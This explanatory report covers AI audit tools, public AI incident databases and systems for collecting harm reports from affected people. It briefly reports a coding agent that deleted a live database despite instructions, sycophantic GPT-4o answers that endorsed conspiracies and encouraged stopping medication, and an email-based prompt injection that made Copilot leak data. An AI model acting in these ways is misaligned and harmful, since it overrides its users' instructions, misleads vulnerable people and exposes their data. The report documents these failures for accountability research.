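# AI accountability beyond evaluation: tools for discovering harms, documenting findings and acting on them

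## What an AI audit needs besides evaluation

An AI audit is an independent assessment of how a deployed AI system performs and whom it harms. The system might rank job applicants, set a family's public benefits, recommend videos or answer medical questions. The method comes from field experiments on discrimination, in which two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord and researchers compare how the landlord treats them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) credits Christian Sandvig and colleagues with applying the method to algorithms in 2014. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, and a New York City law calls for audits of hiring software. But *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls the audit ecosystem "muddled and imprecise".

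Internal auditors work for the company that builds or runs the system, and they count as independent if they are separate from the product and engineering teams. External auditors are journalists, academics, civil society groups, lawyers and regulators. Internal auditors get better access and more cooperation, but the company can suppress their findings more easily. Most external auditors do the work voluntarily, and they often lack both access and cooperation.

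The purpose of an audit is accountability, which means that those who build or run a system must answer for its effects and face consequences. According to Kun, this requires a "forum", such as a regulator, a manager or the voters, with the power to demand information from whoever is responsible, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. An audit report by itself supplies only the information. Kun's model case is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king of England and claim redress, backed by the armed force of all twenty-five.

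Suppose a pharmacy chain's website chatbot doubles the dose of a children's painkiller whenever a parent gives the child's weight in pounds. This fault is a flaw because anyone can reproduce it and it could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. If a parent follows the advice and the child falls ill, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If the parent reads the label on the bottle and catches the error before giving the dose, it is a near miss. Some laws and databases define these terms differently.

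A test of the chatbot could easily miss the problem if the testers entered every weight in kilograms. Evaluation, the part of an audit that measures a system against some standard, begins once somebody has decided what to measure. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen makes a related distinction between exploratory assessment, which searches without fixed boundaries for problems nobody foresaw, and structured assessment, which works within a defined framework, such as a list of known harms. Most of the tools available to auditors today are for structured assessment.

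### A count of the tools

The evidence for that comes from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). One of the five researchers, Deborah Raji, ran a project on open-source audit tools as a fellow at the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. The team defined a tool as any software, service, framework or other artifact that people use to audit AI systems.

In August 2022 they listed 148 tools, 79 of which they already knew from their work. The list drew on academic audits, news articles, government and law-firm reports, existing lists and their own interviews. They sorted the tools into 21 rough categories, then searched Google and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for more examples in categories that seemed to have too few. They read the results of each Google search in pages of 30, stopping after two pages in a row contained no tools. This added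 181 tools by October 2022, and another 61 by September 2023 brought the total to 390. They revised the categories when new examples didn't fit, and ended with seven stages of an audit.

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find out which systems are in use and what harm they may do | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose the principles and rules to audit against | 184 |
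| Transparency infrastructure | Examine a system or its data through access the operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without that access | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what the system does | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Campaign, organise or seek redress over the results | 13 |

These figures come from the paper's text. They add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. The paper's table gives slightly higher figures for every stage except audit communication, with 194 tools for standards and 126 for performance analysis, but the proportions barely change. Later accounts of the study also use a larger total, with 435 tools in Kun and more than 400 in the workshop abstract *Technical AI Governance in Practice*.

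Standards and performance analysis make up almost three quarters of the tools counted, while discovery, communication and advocacy together have 58. The standards group is also less substantial than its size suggests, since it includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar forms of self-assessment. Only 8% of the group's entries came with code or data, and only six were methods for setting standards with the people a system affects. The researchers did extra searching in the sparse categories, including harms discovery, so the true imbalance is probably larger than they report.

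### What auditors said they lacked

The team could learn little from a count of tools about whether anybody needs more of them, so it held 27 interviews, of 30 to 60 minutes each, with 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools. They worked at 24 organisations, including large technology companies, startups, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and advocacy groups.

Auditors ran into difficulties before they tested anything. Outside auditors may not know where AI systems are in use, and several wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their systems, the intended uses and the results of past audits. Many also wanted to work with the people affected by these systems, who can name harms an auditor would not think of. They had few tools for finding such people, and they worried about "participation washing", where an organisation consults a community for show. Public catalogues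 such as the AI Incident Database help somewhat, but as Ojewale and colleagues note, they mostly record harm after the fact and often at second hand.

One of the auditors' most common complaints was that evidence was hard to get. One civil society auditor wished for "something to force people to give me their data". For-profit companies had built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, and auditors had little trust in that access because the company decides what it covers and often wants to know a study's purpose in advance. Some preferred to collect data themselves. One journalist thought that inside access could be "a trap", because a system's outputs are what reach people, and an outsider can study those. Collecting data independently took a lot of custom programming, relied on scrapers that broke all the time, and carried legal risk. The data then had to be cleaned. A government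 auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the survey found no tools for managing or processing audit data.

Evaluation tools were available, but the people using them were also dissatisfied. They found the general frameworks too vague to apply, and some thought the checklists focused too much on fairness and too little on privacy or whether the product worked. An auditor at a startup doubted that some popular methods were valid.

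Almost no tools existed for the stage after evaluation. Both communication tools were for visualising datasets. The researchers found no registry of audit reports or other platform where auditors could post results and journalists and activists could look them up. An auditor about to examine a vendor's product, or a public agency about to buy it, therefore has no obvious way to learn whether someone has already audited it. For most interviewees, tools for this stage were an aspiration. One said that in designing audits "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties".

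*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), an earlier and larger survey of 152 people in the field, had similar findings. About 62% used existing software toolkits, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the audit as a whole. More than 65% called accountability an unmet need, meaning a commitment from the audited organisation to fix the problems within a set time. Its recommendations include telling people when an algorithm is making decisions about them and creating a standard way to report harm. The two studies share an author, Raji, so they are not fully independent.

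### How well the count has aged

The survey has several limits. The team searched in English and could find only publicly listed tools. It recruited interviewees mainly through its own professional contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, with the other five in Europe. A two-page statement of principles counts the same as a large software platform, so the numbers show where people have put their effort, not how good the results are. The collection stopped in September 2023, more than three years ago.

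The researchers put their list online and let readers add to it, but the later publications mostly restate the original finding. Other catalogues have kept adding the same kinds of tools. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) highlights a European Union self-assessment checklist, a set of web-based scoring tools from a Swiss nonprofit, and capAI, a procedure for auditing AI in line with the EU's AI Act. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, was still accepting entries to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in November 2026. They included a 13-point data protection checklist for companies in Qatar and a program that generates fresh test questions and has a second model grade the answers. The OECD sorts its tools into technical, procedural and educational ones, with no separate category for finding harms or acting on them. These few examples can't replace a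 new count, but they give no reason to think that the balance has shifted.

Research on who gets to audit AI is more active. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026) reports on design workshops that used two health applications to explore how people with no AI expertise could audit predictive systems. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026) worked with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, both of which generative AI can misrepresent. These are design studies, and tools ready for a parent or teacher to use are still some way off.

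### Audit washing, and what tools cannot do

More tools could make matters worse through "audit washing", the use of an audit to make a harmful or dubious practice look legitimate. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of software that purportedly predicts "criminality". An auditor can measure its accuracy with good tools and publish a respectable accuracy figure without asking whether anyone should build it. Internal audits carry a similar risk of false assurance.

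Better standards, the usual remedy, help only in part. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples, argues that complying with an audit standard does not necessarily ensure accountability. Much depends on what the rules let companies decide for themselves. If a company can decide that its own hiring software is exempt, an audit requirement may never apply to software that denies people jobs.

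It also matters who pays the auditor. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected public comments on AI accountability, and in its *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) some commenters warn that auditors can be "captured" by the companies that pay them, whatever the formal rules on independence. Traditional audit firms are now moving into this work under EU and British law, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the concern that their standardised procedures, subcontracting and tight timelines will dilute the more ambitious methods researchers have proposed.

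A deeper objection is that the shortage of tools is a symptom of a shortage of power. Ojewale and colleagues take this objection seriously. They cite a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits by Richmond Wong and colleagues, which found that the toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and overlook the institutional barriers those practitioners face. Some of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had met such barriers, including audited organisations that blocked the publication of results. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already concluded that audits were unlikely to achieve accountability without sustained attention to the design of institutions. There is also little evidence that tools change much inside companies. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found that most evaluations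 focused on whether the tools were easy to use, much more than on whether they changed how people develop AI.

The objection seems right about the last stages of an audit but weaker about the early ones. A list of the algorithms that public agencies use, or a form for tenants to report wrongful rejections, needs no company's permission and can be useful within weeks. Forcing a landlord or a software vendor to respond takes a law, a court or damaging publicity. Publicity alone is sometimes enough. Early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores contributed to campaigns that in some cases got the systems changed. Ojewale and colleagues advise auditors to publish concrete demands, such as a recall or a product update, because earlier research found that such demands strongly affect how companies respond.

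### From a harm to a remedy

Kun notes that the seven stages don't explicitly include a discussion between the company and its critics or a change to the system at the end, both of which accountability requires. With these added, the process is long, as the pharmacy chatbot shows. Somebody has to connect the child's illness with the chatbot's advice. If a newspaper covers the case, the case may enter a public database of incidents. Many cases never reach a newspaper, so somebody also has to collect reports from parents, then work out whether a dozen complaints are many or few for a service that thousands of people use.

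An investigator must next reproduce the fault, probably without the chain's help, and tell the chain about it without getting sued or banned from the site. The investigator must also record the finding in writing so that a stranger can check it. The chain may meanwhile have to file its own report with a public authority. Then a regulator, a court or a newspaper has to take up the case, or the parents have to organise and press it themselves, before anyone corrects the dose.

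## Public databases of AI incidents

Anyone who wants to know what harm AI systems have already done will probably start with an incident database, a public catalogue compiled mostly from news reports. Three of these cover AI in general: the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 explainer from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, these kinds of databases depended mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

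According to its website, the AI Incident Database is meant to help engineers, product developers and others look up how recent systems went wrong so they can avoid similar mistakes.

### How an event becomes an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins with a report, meaning a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a social media post. Anyone can submit one. The contributor enters its web address, title, author, date and full text into a form and marks it as an incident or an "issue", the database's word for a hazard that has not yet led to a particular harmful event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that most contributors come across an article and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

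An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask: whether there is a specific event, whether there is an identifiable AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge whether the system helped cause the harm, the editor considers whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI.

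If the report passes, the editor creates a new entry unless one already exists for the same event. The editor writes a title in the past tense, with words like "reportedly" where the facts are in doubt, and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Tags identify the system, its developer, its deployer and those it harmed.

Later reports on the same event go under the same incident. If a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the database has two reports and one incident. If another robotaxi of the same make blocks another ambulance for similar reasons, editors can link that separate event to the first as a "variant". Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By late September the newest entry was number 1697, but this is not a total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

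At the OECD, software does nearly all of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps that the monitor has followed since November 2024:

1. A news-monitoring service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
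2. A small language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
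5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD monitor's software produces a much larger catalogue, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026, but also many more duplicates. It collects articles about an event for four days, and a later article will probably start a new entry. Newspapers can write about a serious case for years. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, of which three cases were left after they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches, six of which were individual cases.

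AIAAIC has the widest scope, and its curators compile it by hand from public sources. According to Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) in *The Agent Incident Registry*, it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Its entries give less detail on some points, such as dates. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of the fields in several databases, lists only a year for AIAAIC entries but a beginning and an end date for those in the AI Incident Database.

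The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near misses in which something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it actually harmed health, property, communities or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, or violated rights, including labour and intellectual property rights. It classifies an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard.

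If a newspaper reported that the pharmacy chatbot described earlier had made a child ill, both databases would list an incident. If the parent had caught the error by reading the bottle, the case would probably be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second. If a researcher had only demonstrated the fault, it would count as an issue in the first. AIAAIC could also have an entry for a public dispute about whether a pharmacy should use such a chatbot.

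### Ratings and registries built on the databases

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds harm ratings to incidents in the AI Incident Database. A language model assesses the reports on each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The company Arcola AI built and runs the software, according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten of the categories are based on an earlier CSET taxonomy, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The ratings apply to single incidents, so they miss harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. A rating of "negligible" can also mean that the reports mentioned no harm of that kind. An earlier tool, which Mylius (2025) described in *Scalable AI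 Incident Classification*, used a language model to sort the same incidents by type of risk.

The tracker's team says that its model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the team has not yet published the article with the evidence. Mengesha and colleagues give figures for a similar task. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decide whether entries in the AI Incident Database matched a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles or one about chatbots. They compared its answers with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

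| Topic and judgement | Model with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: overall match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Self-driving vehicles: who or what was at risk | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Self-driving vehicles: whether the harmful event occurred | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: overall match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots: who or what was at risk | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: whether the harmful event occurred | 0.83 | 0.87 |

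The model agreed with people on the overall decision somewhat more than they agreed with one another, but it was clearly worse at recognising the harmful event in the vehicle cases. Only three people rated the vehicle cases and four the chatbot cases, and the model ran once. Mengesha and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and note that one person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot cases, possibly because that person had seen its labels. The model is old, and newer ones may do better. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels are true, because a mistake in the original newspaper story would mislead both the people and the model.

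The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, has a narrower scope. It covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools such as email or a web browser, and some robots and self-driving vehicles. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records, each with a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

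The databases also separate harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. This counts as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

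Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends heavily on who publishes. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records, and only five of those involve realised harm. In a narrower set of 336 records, excluding the ten most frequent sources raised the share with realised harm from 24% to 40%.

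The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent is a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and in every case an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A company that tested its agent only with InjecAgent would learn nothing about such failures.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

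Many harms never reach any of these catalogues. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass. Someone must be able to notice the harm (detection) and recognise that an AI system failed (attribution). A record must exist and survive (recording), and it must reach somebody who reports it (disclosure). The database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

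In an invented example, tenant-screening software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, and 60% of the remaining cases pass each filter between the harm and a database entry. 600 people realise that something went wrong, and 360 of them work out that software was involved. In 216 cases, a letter or email survives as proof. About 130 of those reach a journalist or someone else who reports them, a database picks up 78, and 47 fit its definition of an incident. More than 95% of the cases are lost, even though most of the remaining cases pass each filter. The 47 might even be recorded as a single incident, since they all concern one program.

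If a second hypothetical kind of failure also hurt 1,000 people, but so dramatically that 95% of cases got through each filter, about 735 cases would reach the database. A reader comparing the two totals would think the second kind almost 16 times as common as the first, though they were equally common.

Public databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously the work of AI, with vocal English-speaking victims who have the means to pursue a complaint. Typical examples are a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias that people challenge in court has a moderate chance of being recorded. The harms most likely to go missing are slow or spread thinly over many people, especially people who are poor or live far from the big news organisations. Mengesha and colleagues give the example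 of a credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. Nobody there can afford to bring a case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

The chatbot search suggests how many incidents a database can miss. It found 12 matches in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated, largely from OpenAI's published figures, that a chatbot responded badly in 4 million conversations with American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of those conversations may have led to no injury, and estimating rates of harm has its own problems, but no plausible correction would eliminate such a large difference.

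### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study to draw on all three databases. It covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The study codes each incident by the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved.

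Harm to dignity and social identity was the largest category of harm to the child, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm with 409, loss of autonomy with 135 and physical harm with 85. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. In one such incident in 2023, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes.

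Jiao and colleagues attribute only 196 incidents mainly to a technical failure of the AI, compared with 779 mainly to failures in how people designed, deployed or governed the system, and 297 to misuse. In one of the technical failures, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

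That supports looking for harm before deciding what to test, but the labels behind it are not very reliable. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which is similar to kappa), was 0.67 for the type of failure and 0.73 for the type of harm. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional.

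The choice of sources matters more. The OECD monitor supplied 86% of the incidents, so the totals largely reflect what newspapers chose to cover. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that slow and private harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted. They also caution that sexualised images, the harm most often reported publicly, may not be the most common.

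They also acknowledge that the data include no child's own account. Every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. They call this "a substantive gap in the harm picture", and filling it would take some effort. The girls in Almendralejo, for example, had never used the app, so a complaint button inside it would not have reached them.

### How the maintainers answer their critics

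The people who run these databases concede much of the criticism. One complaint is that the entries are second-hand. The OECD doesn't verify the articles it collects and warns of errors and omissions. At the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer a court filing, a recall notice or an official investigation where one exists, and to keep the word "allegedly" until a court or regulator has made a finding. These precautions reasonably address the complaint for a reader who checks the sources for a single case, but they are much less helpful to a researcher who counts entries across the whole database.

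Atherton and McGregor also expect English-language reporting, rich countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented, and they advise editors to search local and foreign-language outlets. Some contributors use machine translation. In September 2026, the newest entries on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included a German-language report about a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zürich. Readers can't tell from the two studies above how much these efforts have helped, because neither Jiao and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues recorded the countries where the incidents happened.

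Incidents can also take years to enter the database. The same page listed the case of a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife, and the news story behind it dated from October 2022. A four-year delay hardly matters to an engineer studying old failures, but it makes the database useless as an early warning. Editors may add a note to explain such a delay. The OECD's software works within days, but that speed is also why one case can turn into several entries.

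The Kansas case also shows that people can disagree about whether to attribute a harm to AI. The plate reader apparently worked as its makers intended, and a police officer abused it. The case passes the editors' test because he could hardly have followed her in the same way without the device, but some people would call it a crime by a policeman rather than an AI incident. More serious errors are possible, such as recording a genuine video as a deepfake. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to revise, reclassify or remove an entry when later reporting undermines it, but copies that researchers downloaded earlier will still contain the error.

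Missing information about causes is harder to fix. Newspapers can usually report what happened to the victim, but seldom what went wrong inside the system or which safeguards failed. In 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources don't mention how the safeguards performed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Atherton and McGregor add that listing a system as "implicated" doesn't prove that it had a technical defect or that anyone broke the law.

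### What the databases are good for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for information about incidents, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. The existing databases are reasonably good for preventing repeats. A hospital that is about to buy software to write up doctors' appointments can find the case of an Australian patient whose records wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, and check for that kind of error. The databases help with spotting new risks only after someone else has noticed the problem and a journalist has written about it. Checking safeguards and estimating risks for insurers would require information about what caused the incidents and how many people used each system.

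Atherton and McGregor themselves describe the database as "weakest when treated as a complete statistical census" and warn against using its totals to compare the safety of companies. The OECD also makes the limits of its data clear in the title of its analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. The analysis sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks how coverage of each theme changes over time, which news data can measure.

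Anyone building a better incident database could still copy much from the existing ones. The AI Incident Database gives every incident a permanent number and keeps source documents separate from the event summary, so readers can check the summary against the sources. The Agent Incident Registry includes supporting quotations and distinguishes realised from demonstrated harm. The OECD monitor is the best model for covering a lot of news with little effort, as long as a person removes duplicates before anyone counts the incidents.

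The missing information on causes would have to come from sources other than the news. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private data from their policyholders. They also propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's for aviation. Unlike the volunteers, insurers can refuse to settle a large claim until the customer provides a technical report on what went wrong. The paper recommends that insurers encourage or require such reports.

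## Collecting reports from the people affected

Incident databases rely mostly on journalists, but people can also report harm themselves. ChatGPT users did this in April 2025, although nobody had set up a form or an office to receive their reports. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how complaints soon spread online. Users found the new version annoyingly flattering. More worryingly, it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday, began to restore the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

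According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests before it launched the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) that could delay a launch, and it released the update.

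OpenAI was already collecting feedback from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It had used these ratings as an extra signal in training the update and concluded that they had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Someone whom a chatbot has just praised for giving up their medication may well press thumbs-up. A form for reporting harm therefore needs a different question from whether the user liked the answer.

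### What spreads on social media and what doesn't

Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X worked as a crude way of counting complaints. OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend, so outsiders can't tell how much the public posts mattered. The problem was unusually well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everybody at once, anyone could reproduce it, and the results were often funny or shocking.

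Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the update couldn't fully explain them. National magazines picked up the story, but no comparably quick change followed. Dai and colleagues suggest that Reddit threads and magazine features present individual stories, which are less persuasive as evidence of a general fault. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring an old version but had no such remedy for the delusions. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a fault that takes a month of private conversation to appear is hard to demonstrate in a social media post.

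*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) named the practice that the ChatGPT users were engaged in, where people notice a problem while using a system and then investigate it, often together. The paper argues that they can find faults that organised audits miss, even if they don't know how the algorithm works. They know things that a company's testers may not, such as how a phrase sounds in their own culture. However, the paper drew its cases from controversies already prominent on social media, so its evidence leaves out complaints that nobody shared.

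Researchers have since tried to make this kind of auditing depend less on luck. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *WeAudit*, a website where ordinary users test an image generator and report what they find. They first watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, try a generator with little help. All of them struggled to explain what was harmful about an image, even when they sensed something was wrong. One noticed that the "poor people" in the pictures all dressed alike but couldn't say why this was a problem.

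The WeAudit form therefore splits the explanation into separate questions about what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like with the problem fixed. Developers may never adopt the suggested fix, but the answer often makes clear what the user objected to. Users can also tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know, so the developer learns something about their perspective without collecting much personal data.

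In the main study, 45 students at an American university filed 164 reports, and 74% of these compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until they appeared next to much higher-quality pictures of "Indian people". This need for comparison is a serious difficulty for any system of individual reports, because a person who sees only their own result, such as a rejected loan application, often cannot know that somebody else got a better one.

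The ten industry practitioners who reviewed the students' reports found them useful, but the reports covered a narrow range of problems. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. Students who looked at more of the site's worked examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, though many of those reports were variations on the examples. The students had received a lesson on AI harms and time to look for them, so the study gives little evidence of how many people would report a problem without being asked.

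Deng and colleagues then paid 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the student found the images harmful. In a few cases most of the checkers could not, although everyone on the research team could. The team suspects that few of the checkers belonged to the same communities as the students who wrote these reports. Filtering complaints by majority vote is therefore risky, because it may discard those that only a minority is in a position to make.

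AI can help people find more faults, but it can also make their reports weaker evidence. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI assistants. The assistants suggested lines of attack, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. Attempts to make the chatbot misbehave succeeded 14.2% of the time with this help and 4.0% without it. But the participants often accepted the assistants' judgements and drafts with little change. If one assistant drafted a thousand complaints, they might look alike because of the assistant rather than the product.

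### Five established reporting systems

Other fields have collected such reports for decades. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 reporting systems as possible models for AI. The table describes five systems, four from fields outside AI and one for automated driving.

| System | Who reports | What protects or compels them | Who reads the reports | What can follow |
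|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others | Voluntary, with confidentiality and some immunity from penalties | Analysts at NASA, the space agency | Alerts to whoever can remove the hazard |
| Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) | Patients and health workers | Mostly voluntary, with protection from civil liability for providers | Two federal health agencies, the CDC and the FDA | Research into a suspected side effect and public warnings |
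| MAUDE, the FDA's medical-device database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals; also patients and health workers | Mandatory for the first three, voluntary for the others | The FDA | Investigations and recalls |
| Consumer Complaint Database | Customers of banks and other financial companies | Voluntary, but the company must respond | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the company | A reply to the customer |
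| Crash reporting for automated driving | Companies that make or operate the vehicles | Mandatory | The road-safety regulator, NHTSA | Investigations and recalls |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after a crash that better information sharing might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

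The US aviation regulator, the FAA, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. An analyst removes anything that could identify the person who filed a report. Reporting can also protect a pilot from losing their licence over an unintentional violation, but not over an accident or a crime.

The system's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight, such as take-off and landing.

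Reports can also pile up without anyone acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Christie (2025), in *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, found at least 15 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) of aeroplanes and helicopters flying dangerously close together there, the earliest from 1991. In 2015 a crew reported almost hitting a helicopter after controllers had switched their landing from runway 1 to runway 33, the same switch the jet made before the 2025 collision.

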